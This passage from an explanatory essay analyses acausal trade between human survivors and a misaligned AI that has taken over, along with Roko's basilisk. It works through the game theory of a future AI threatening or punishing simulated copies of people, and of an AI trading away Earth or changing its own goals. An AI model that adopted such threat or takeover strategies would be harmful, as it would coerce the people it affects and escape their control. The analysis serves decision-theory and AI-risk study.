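In another version of the offer, the AI would hand over half the universe, and the humans would use their half to simulate many copies of the AI and reward the generous ones. Soares argues that the AI would lose by accepting. If it keeps everything, it has the whole universe, but if it gives up half and the humans return 1% of the universe as a reward, it has only 51%. Simulations can't change this, because the humans have only what the AI gave them. Matolcsi's offer avoids the problem because the reward comes from worlds where humans won without the AI's help.

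### Which world should the survivors simulate?

Soares objected that the survivors wouldn't know which worlds had been lost. He compared their task to working out the history of a gas released from the corner of a box. Once the gas has filled the box, anyone can describe a plausible arrangement of the molecules, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, survivors could easily invent plausible lost civilizations, but very few of these would have really existed.

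Suppose the survivors are missing N bits of information about which civilizations were lost. Each missing bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a simulation matches a particular real world only about once in 2^N attempts. With N = 50, that is about once in 10^15. Soares thought 50 would be optimistic and 1,000 was quite possible. If the survivors also have to spend resources on every wrong guess, they can offer almost nothing to the AI they want to reach.

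Matolcsi's answer was that simulators can influence a real AI without simulating that particular AI. In the example, two AIs have different goals and histories, and one is in the real world while the other is in a simulation. Each knows that exactly one of them is simulated, but not which. The simulated one will receive 10 planets if it gives up one. With even odds of being the simulated one, each expects to gain 5 planets and lose half a planet on average, so both give one up. The people in the real world are spared, although nobody simulated their AI or knew that it existed.

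Soares eventually accepted this while working out the terms of a bet Matolcsi had proposed on who was right. He concluded that this part of his argument was "straightforwardly incorrect". An AI should take the offer as long as it can't tell the simulated worlds from real ones. The simulators could also avoid guesswork by waiting until a real alien species in their region was about to release an AI, and hiding themselves from it.

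A later exchange under the post qualified the concession. A reader argued that most invented worlds would differ from real ones in ways a good enough reasoner could notice. Soares agreed that it would be quite hard to make a superintelligence doubt where it was, unless its simulators hid around a real species. But in that case, he said, the simulators would not need to hide. They could openly buy the captured people from the AI for one star and give those people a second star. He therefore thinks the whole proposal amounts to selling humans to aliens, who may not be kind.

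### How often do humans succeed?

Soares's other main objection is that h may be extremely small. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of building a friendly AI may be unsure whether nearly all worlds like ours succeed or nearly all fail, rather than believing that 20% of them succeed. An AI that has just taken over has strong evidence that nearly all fail.

He discusses this in terms of branches of a quantum multiverse, which separate when chance events turn out differently. If our world is 75 even-odds events away from success, only one branch in 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22, succeeds. At about that point, he estimates, the survivors would struggle to buy one star for each lost world even if they gave up everything they owned.

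Matolcsi replies that the survivors could also come from branches that separated from ours 200 years ago, or from any civilization similar enough to make the same kind of offer. Soares sees a trade-off. People in nearby branches would care most about us, but nearly all of them would be dead. More distant civilizations would survive more often, but they would have many more lost worlds to think about and less reason to care about ours in particular.

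Greenblatt argued that even fairly recent branches must differ by more than this in their chances. Suppose that Soares's life's work lowers the risk of an AI takeover by just one in 10 billion. His birth probably depended on a few chance events, so those events changed humanity's chances by about one in 10 billion, vastly more than one in 2^75. Soares agreed that 75 events would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago. His best guess was that they wouldn't be enough today if Earth is doomed, but he had not thought about it in detail.

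Greenblatt's argument makes 2^−75 look much too low for people who share most of our history, but it doesn't show that h is high enough. Greenblatt himself says that trade would be difficult if only one branch in 10 billion survived. By the formula above, survivors at that rate could still compensate the AI for giving up one planet, but not for giving up a hundred-millionth of its resources.

### Would the survivors keep their promise?

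The offer depends on survivors giving up planets to save worlds other than their own. Matolcsi wanted to commit in advance because he expected to feel less strongly about it later. A million years from now, with his friends and family safe, he might decide that 10 planets were worth more than one doomed Earth.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers who proposed paying AIs that admit to scheming, advised against making this commitment. He thought acausal trade could be very dangerous and that people should commit only to thinking carefully about the scheme later. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could commit at all, since nothing we do today would bind people living after such a transformation. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books if they ever become rich, which the adult will ignore. Nelson's 2012 list includes the same problem under the name "credibility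 gap".

Another reader replied that an AI unable to settle the question could assume a 50% chance of payment. This would halve the expected reward to 5 planets and raise the threshold for r from 1/11 to 1/6, so the offer could still be worth taking. But there are reasons to expect a lower chance, which makes Dai's objection more serious. People today value their last dollar much less than their first, so giving up a hundred-millionth of their wealth is easy. Future people who value every additional planet equally would find it harder.

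The survivors are much like the hitchhiker at the cash machine, except that they don't owe anyone for a ride. Updateless people would pay if paying had looked like the best policy before they knew which world they were in. Dai said in the same discussion that he no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, though he still prefers it to the alternatives. If its inventor isn't sure that his future self will follow it, an AI can hardly count on everyone else to follow it. But the offer doesn't need everyone's support, because a small group of wealthy survivors could pay for it if the others let them.

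Even a reliable promise would leave people in danger during the takeover. Matolcsi expects an AI to risk losing a few planets if killing people would help it take over before a rival does.

### Simulating others in order to trade with them

In a 2026 post, *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Tom Davidson asked whether we might already be in such a simulation. He argues that our world is just what a trader would want to study, because we seem close to being able to make binding deals. Simulations show who ends up in power, what they want and whether they would trade. Even if someone is running our world for entertainment, they could sell this information to neighbors who want to trade with civilizations elsewhere.

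One participant objected that the title was too confident, because every known decision theory has serious flaws and we can't yet be sure that acausal trade is possible. They added that the simulators might not believe in such trade, or might not want anything we have. Another participant replied that even CDT allows trade based on simulations, so some powerful agents would probably engage in it whichever theory they followed. CDT does allow this for an agent that thinks it may be the simulated one. But it doesn't explain why a CDT agent would spend resources running the simulations, since being generous to simulated strangers doesn't cause anyone in another universe to be generous in return.

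The most useful objection was about free riders. There may be far too many civilizations to simulate them all, so traders would have to simulate a sample and match its average generosity. A civilization could then benefit from the generosity of others without being generous itself, which is also the weakness of a base-rate bet. Someone answered that if every civilization simulates a million others, each will also be simulated a million times on average, however many civilizations there are. If each helps only the generous civilizations it has simulated, a free rider gets nothing. The participants didn't settle whether civilizations that can't communicate would all adopt this rule.

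### A bargain, a trade or a gamble?

Matolcsi's scheme isn't a bargain with the past. The people who release the real AI may know nothing about the offer, and they would have released the AI whether or not it was going to spare them, so it has no reason to repay them. The sceptic could therefore accept the scheme and still hold that people can't strike a deal with a mind they can't predict.

For a CDT agent, the scheme is an ordinary gamble. The AI doesn't know whether it is in a simulation, and it gives up one planet for a chance of getting ten. If it learned for certain that its world was real, and had not yet changed its code, it would stop cooperating. When a real AI spares Earth for this reason, people survive and the AI loses its bet, although the bet was sensible.

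For an updateless agent, Matolcsi's proposal can be a trade between possible worlds. Such an AI might spare Earth even after learning that its world is real, because a policy of sparing people earns more planets across all the worlds where an AI like it might find itself. Matolcsi regards the proposal as basically a form of acausal trade. But the humans who give up planets have already survived, so they gain from sparing people in another world only if they care about those people, or if they judge the arrangement as they would have before knowing whether their own world would be saved.

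## Could a future agent use the same mechanism to threaten people now?

Matolcsi's scheme tries to win over a future AI with rewards. A future AI might similarly influence people today with threats. If people foresee that it will harm those who didn't help build it, they may help out of fear, even though it doesn't exist yet.

In July 2010, a LessWrong user, Roko Mijic, described a future AI that makes this kind of threat. The AI is otherwise benevolent and wants to exist sooner so that it can save more lives. It therefore punishes people who foresaw it and didn't do all they could to bring it about, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. Mijic suggested that an AI designed to do what humanity would want if people knew more might behave this way. He reportedly meant this as an argument against building such an AI. The scenario became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature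 that kills with its stare, because only people who have thought about the AI have anything to fear from it.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. *Roko's basilisk* describes this as part of a general policy against spreading potentially harmful ideas. He didn't think the argument worked, but worried that some variant of it might. Most LessWrong users didn't accept the argument either. The sceptic's claim that a later party can bargain only with someone who simulates it comes from a discussion of this scenario.

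### The threat as a game

The discussion under Steiner's post sets out the payoffs below. The AI's payoff comes first and the person's second.

| | AI punishes | AI does not punish |
|---|---|---|
| Person gives in | 10, −1 | 11, −1 |
| Person refuses | −1, −10 | 0, 0 |

Punishing lowers the AI's payoff by one unit whether the person gives in or refuses, so the AI does better not to punish. A person who realizes this will refuse, because refusing is worth 0 and giving in is worth −1. "Refuse, do not punish" is therefore the only equilibrium. The AI would much prefer the 11 it gets when people give in, but wanting people to be afraid isn't enough to make them give in.

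Yudkowsky makes the same point using causal decision theory (CDT) in a statement that *Roko's basilisk* quotes. By the time the AI can punish anyone, people have already helped or not, and punishing them can't change that. Even a CDT agent that bound itself to carry out threats would have no reason to extend that commitment to people who decided whether to help before it existed.

Even a person who follows CDT should give in to the threat if they think punishment is likely enough, because the punishment would come after their choice and be caused by it. Only the AI needs an unusual decision theory, because it has to carry out the punishment when doing so no longer benefits it.

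This also distinguishes the threat from a warning. If a borrower stops paying a mortgage, the bank repossesses the house to recover its money, and would do so even if the borrower had never thought about repossession. The AI's punishment has no such purpose. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* describes blackmail as a situation in which someone else's decision leaves a person with two options that are both worse than the default. Here the options are −1 and −10, and the default is 0. The post also raises the question of whether "blackmail" is a basic concept of decision theory or just a label for situations that trigger a protective psychological reaction, as rudeness does.

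### Punishment as a policy

In the table, the AI takes a loss from punishment even when the person gives in, perhaps because it has to keep the threat ready. Suppose instead that the AI has a policy of punishing only people who refuse, and takes a loss only when it punishes someone. The arithmetic below is an addition to the discussion.

Let g0 be the probability that a person gives in if the AI has no such policy, and g0 + s the probability if it does. The AI's average payoffs are then:

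- Without the policy: 11 × g0
- With the policy: 11 × (g0 + s) − (1 − g0 − s)

The policy is better for the AI only if 12s > 1 − g0, or

s > (1 − g0)/12.

The threat has to persuade a little over 8% of people if nobody would help without it, and a little over 4% if half would help anyway.

Here s measures sensitivity, or how much people's behavior depends on whether this particular AI would punish them. If people today can't tell whether it would, s is zero and the policy never benefits the AI, as the sceptic argues. The AI gets no extra help and uses up resources punishing everyone who refused. The value of s could even be negative, since people who foresee a threatening AI may try to stop anyone from building it.

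A LessWrong reader asked why the AI wouldn't reward its helpers instead. If a reward also reduces the AI's payoff by one unit, each helper is worth 10 instead of 11, and rewarding them is better than doing nothing only if s > g0/10. The table compares the two policies.

| Share who would help anyway (g0) | Extra share a threat must persuade | Extra share a reward must persuade |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% | Anyone at all |
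| 10% | 7.5% | 1% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.8% | 9% |

Carrying out a threat takes few resources when most people would help anyway, because the AI has few people to punish, whereas rewarding helpers takes few resources when few people would help. Neither benefits the AI if people's behavior doesn't depend on its policy.

When only refusers are punished, the game has another equilibrium, in which the AI has the policy of punishing them and everyone gives in. People give in because refusing would get them −10 instead of −1, so the AI never has to punish anyone. Game theorists usually rule out such equilibria because the threat isn't credible. If someone did refuse, the AI would do better not to punish them. But an updateless AI might carry out the threat anyway, if the policy had looked best before it knew what people would do. So the fact that punishment is wasteful once the AI exists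 isn't a sufficient argument against the basilisk.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

A person who can't rule out the threat might still give in to be safe. Let p be the chance that a refuser is punished. With the payoffs above, a person loses 10p on average by refusing and 1 by giving in, so giving in is better only if p is above 10%. But if the punishment is a trillion times as bad as giving in, giving in is better whenever p is above one in a trillion.

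If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, any threat with a probability above zero of being real can justify giving in, provided the punishment is bad enough. This problem is called Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that it is rational to act as if God exists. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives an example in which someone who claims to control the universe threatens an AI that wants paperclips. They will eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. The AI gives in even if it believes there is only a 10^-12 chance that the threat is real. The paper suggests that an AI might change its own goals to protect itself from such threats.

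This problem is smaller for a person whose utilities have a limit. If nothing can be more than a million times as bad as giving in, they can ignore any threat with a probability below one in a million. The probability may also fall as the threatened harm grows, since anyone can describe a larger punishment without making it more likely.

Estimates of the probability vary enormously. One participant in a LessWrong discussion put it at about one in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100. They said the threat would come true only if enough information about the person's brain survived and the AI thought the person worth simulating. The AI would also have to prefer punishing them to every other use of the simulation, and have some motive for punishing someone who could no longer affect anything. This would also require that no other powerful AI step in to stop the waste. The person they were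 answering thought responding to the basilisk would change the chance of something significant happening by more than one in 1,000. Neither estimate is based on data. If the punishment is a million times as bad as giving in, refusing is better under the first estimate and giving in is better under the second.

This argument concerns what a frightened person should do, and it gives the AI no reason to punish anyone. People who give in because they can't rule out a terrible punishment will do so whether or not the actual AI would punish them, so their fear increases g0 and leaves s at zero.

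### AIs with opposite demands

Someone who takes very small probabilities seriously also has to consider other possible AIs. One might punish everyone who helped a rival AI. Another might punish people for giving in to threats, to keep threats from succeeding.

Let D be how many times worse the punishment is than the cost of giving in. Let p1 be the chance that an AI punishes those who refuse, and p2 the chance that one punishes those who give in equally severely. Giving in is then better only if

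p1 − p2 > 1/D.

If the two chances are equal, the threats cancel out and the person should refuse. But when D is a trillion, even a difference of two in a trillion is enough to favor giving in, and the chances are very unlikely to match that closely.

People who worry about the basilisk have argued that the chances are probably unequal. *Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* maintains that the usual reasons for dismissing the scenario are inconclusive. A LessWrong user argued that almost any AI benefits from existing, so it would more naturally demand help in being built than demand the opposite. AIs that don't share human values might also act together, since they would all want people to help create such AIs. Another user replied that these AIs would probably differ from each other as much as they differ from an AI with human values. Helping to build one also makes the others less likely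 to exist, so they have no obvious common demand.

The reply is persuasive about what a person should do in practice. Giving money to one laboratory, for example, might help it build its AI before a rival does, and the rival's AI might have been the one making the threat. The threats may not cancel exactly, but a person who doesn't know whether the remaining difference favors giving in or refusing has no more reason to do one than the other.

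### Fear of an imagined AI

*Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* calls an argument compelling if knowing about it predictably changes what people do. The basilisk may be compelling in this sense, because Mijic reported that it had given someone nightmares. But the AI benefits from punishing people only if their behavior responds to what it actually chooses, and people frightened by a blog post are responding to an AI they have imagined.

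Suppose the idea alone persuades 20% of those who hear about it to help. Many years later, an AI comes to exist and considers whether to punish the other 80%. The 20% helped because of an argument about AIs in general, so they would have helped even if this AI were going to punish nobody. It gets 2.2 on average if it punishes nobody and 1.4 if it punishes the refusers. The people face the same problem as the makers of Soares's boxed AI, except that they are betting on a harmful AI instead of an honest one.

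One LessWrong user objected that the imagined AI and the real one might be linked. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser's decision matters because Omega has worked through the same reasoning. A person who thinks carefully about the basilisk is in Omega's position, although with far less knowledge, and the AI is in the chooser's. If the person has followed the AI's reasoning correctly, the AI's decision affects what the person expects.

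But the person would have to be right about the part of the AI's reasoning that leads to punishment. They would need a method that usually gives a different answer when the AI's decision is different. Imagining an AI that punishes people isn't enough, because they could imagine it just as vividly if the real AI were going to conclude that punishment was pointless.

A person might also worry that they are already one of the AI's simulations. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* discusses whether a large number of simulated copies should make someone more confident that they are simulated. On one view it shouldn't, because there is exactly one observer who is "me" whether or not the scenario is real. The paper doesn't settle which way of assigning the probabilities is right. Someone who did think they were simulated would have an ordinary causal reason to avoid punishment. But the AI would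 gain nothing from creating the simulations unless the chance of being in one had changed what the original people did.

### Refusing as a policy

People can also make s zero by refusing no matter what they expect the AI to do. An AI that understands this has no reason to adopt the policy. Soares therefore holds that agents following a logical decision theory (LDT) don't give in to threats. *Roko's basilisk* adds that some decision theories let an agent carry out such threats by the same methods that let it cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but that this doesn't make the agent itself vulnerable to blackmail.

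Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent called Fiona who follows functional decision theory (FDT) and receives a blackmail letter. When she imagines refusing, she imagines a world in which the letter never came. Schwarz objects that someone who is already being blackmailed should pay. His objection has much less force against refusing the basilisk, because the person refusing has received no letter and has only imagined that an AI might one day want to send one.

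People can deter a threat without refusing every time. Suppose that in a game of chicken, each driver expects 2 from a fair agreement, a driver whose opponent swerves gets 5, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. If one driver has committed to going straight, the other can swerve 97% of the time and still leave the bully with slightly less than 2, because the bully loses so much in a crash that a small chance of one is enough. The AI loses very little by comparison when it punishes people, so people have to refuse more often. If nobody would help without the threat, the threat becomes worthwhile once people give in more than one time in 12. If their help were worth a billion times as much to the AI as it loses by punishing them, they could give in only about once in a billion times, so in practice they would always have to refuse.

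However, if one person refuses but enough others give in, the AI may still find the policy worthwhile and punish the few who refuse. A refuser therefore has to hope that others refuse too, or that the AI treats people differently depending on how each responds to threats.

#### Can the AI commit too?

A LessWrong reader objected that an AI making a threat and the person it threatens face the same choice. The person wants to commit to refusing and the AI to punishing refusal, each regardless of what the other does, so that the other gives up. If both commit, the AI gets −1 and the person gets −10. FDT doesn't determine which side should yield, and nobody has a formal version of LDT from which to derive the answer.

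Something outside the two strategies would have to favor one side. Targets might cooperate with one another, since they all benefit when threats fail. Yudkowsky has argued that sane agents should strongly oppose anyone who bargains by threatening to bring about what others most want to avoid. But the reader pointed out that other considerations may favor the threatener and wasn't convinced that targets would usually win.

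*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* includes a proposal that people commit to building thousands of AIs that would simulate the whole situation and punish the blackmailer. The same doubts apply to this counter-threat, because carrying it out would gain people nothing and a superintelligence could probably predict that they wouldn't do it.

People have an advantage over the basilisk that they wouldn't have in every case of blackmail, because they act before the AI exists. The AI can find out whether they refused before it settles on a policy, and threatening people who have already refused is useless. The AI's commitment can come first only if people predict it, as in the commitment races that Kokotajlo describes.

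*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a "retro-blackmail" problem in which a researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI and may use it to determine whether blackmail would work. As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent's resolution to refuse doesn't apply to someone who copied its code before it made the resolution. The paper looks for a theory under which the agent would recognize that the earlier version of itself will consider the same resolution and reach the same conclusion. Evidential decision theory (EDT) has a similar weakness.

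### If people can partly model the AI

The claim that s is zero depends on people being unable to tell what the AI will do. But as Soares argues in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, an agent's decision procedure may run long before the whole agent exists. If someone today can reason accurately about the part of an AI that decides whether to punish, the AI's decision could influence what that person does.

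Even a little skill at telling genuine threats from empty ones might be enough to make the policy worthwhile for the agent. If people did this as well as the participants in Bond and DePaulo's studies told true statements from false ones, they would believe 61% of genuine threats and 53% of empty ones. If everyone who believed a threat gave in, s would be 8 percentage points, which is above the 3.9 points at which the policy becomes worthwhile. This is only an illustration, because those participants were judging people, and there is no evidence that anyone can do as well with an AI that doesn't exist.

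If only one in ten of those who believed a threat gave in, s would fall to 0.8 percentage points, while the threshold would rise to 7.9. The AI would no longer gain from the policy, even though people would be just as good at recognizing threats. Widespread refusal therefore protects people even if they can partly model the AI, as long as the AI adopts only policies it gains from. A CDT agent would still have no reason to punish people from before its time, however well they understood it.

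The other replies weaken as people's models of future AIs improve. Someone who could predict which AIs were likely to exist and what they would demand couldn't assume that opposing threats cancel out. Their fear would also depend more on the real AI and less on an imagined one.

The same skill would make it easier to make deals with a later AI, so people who had it would want to accept good offers and ignore threats. To tell the two apart, they would need to agree on what counts as the default. An AI that rewarded its helpers and left everyone else alone would be making an offer, but if people thought it owed everyone a share of its wealth, they could see the same policy as a threat to withhold that share from anyone who didn't help.
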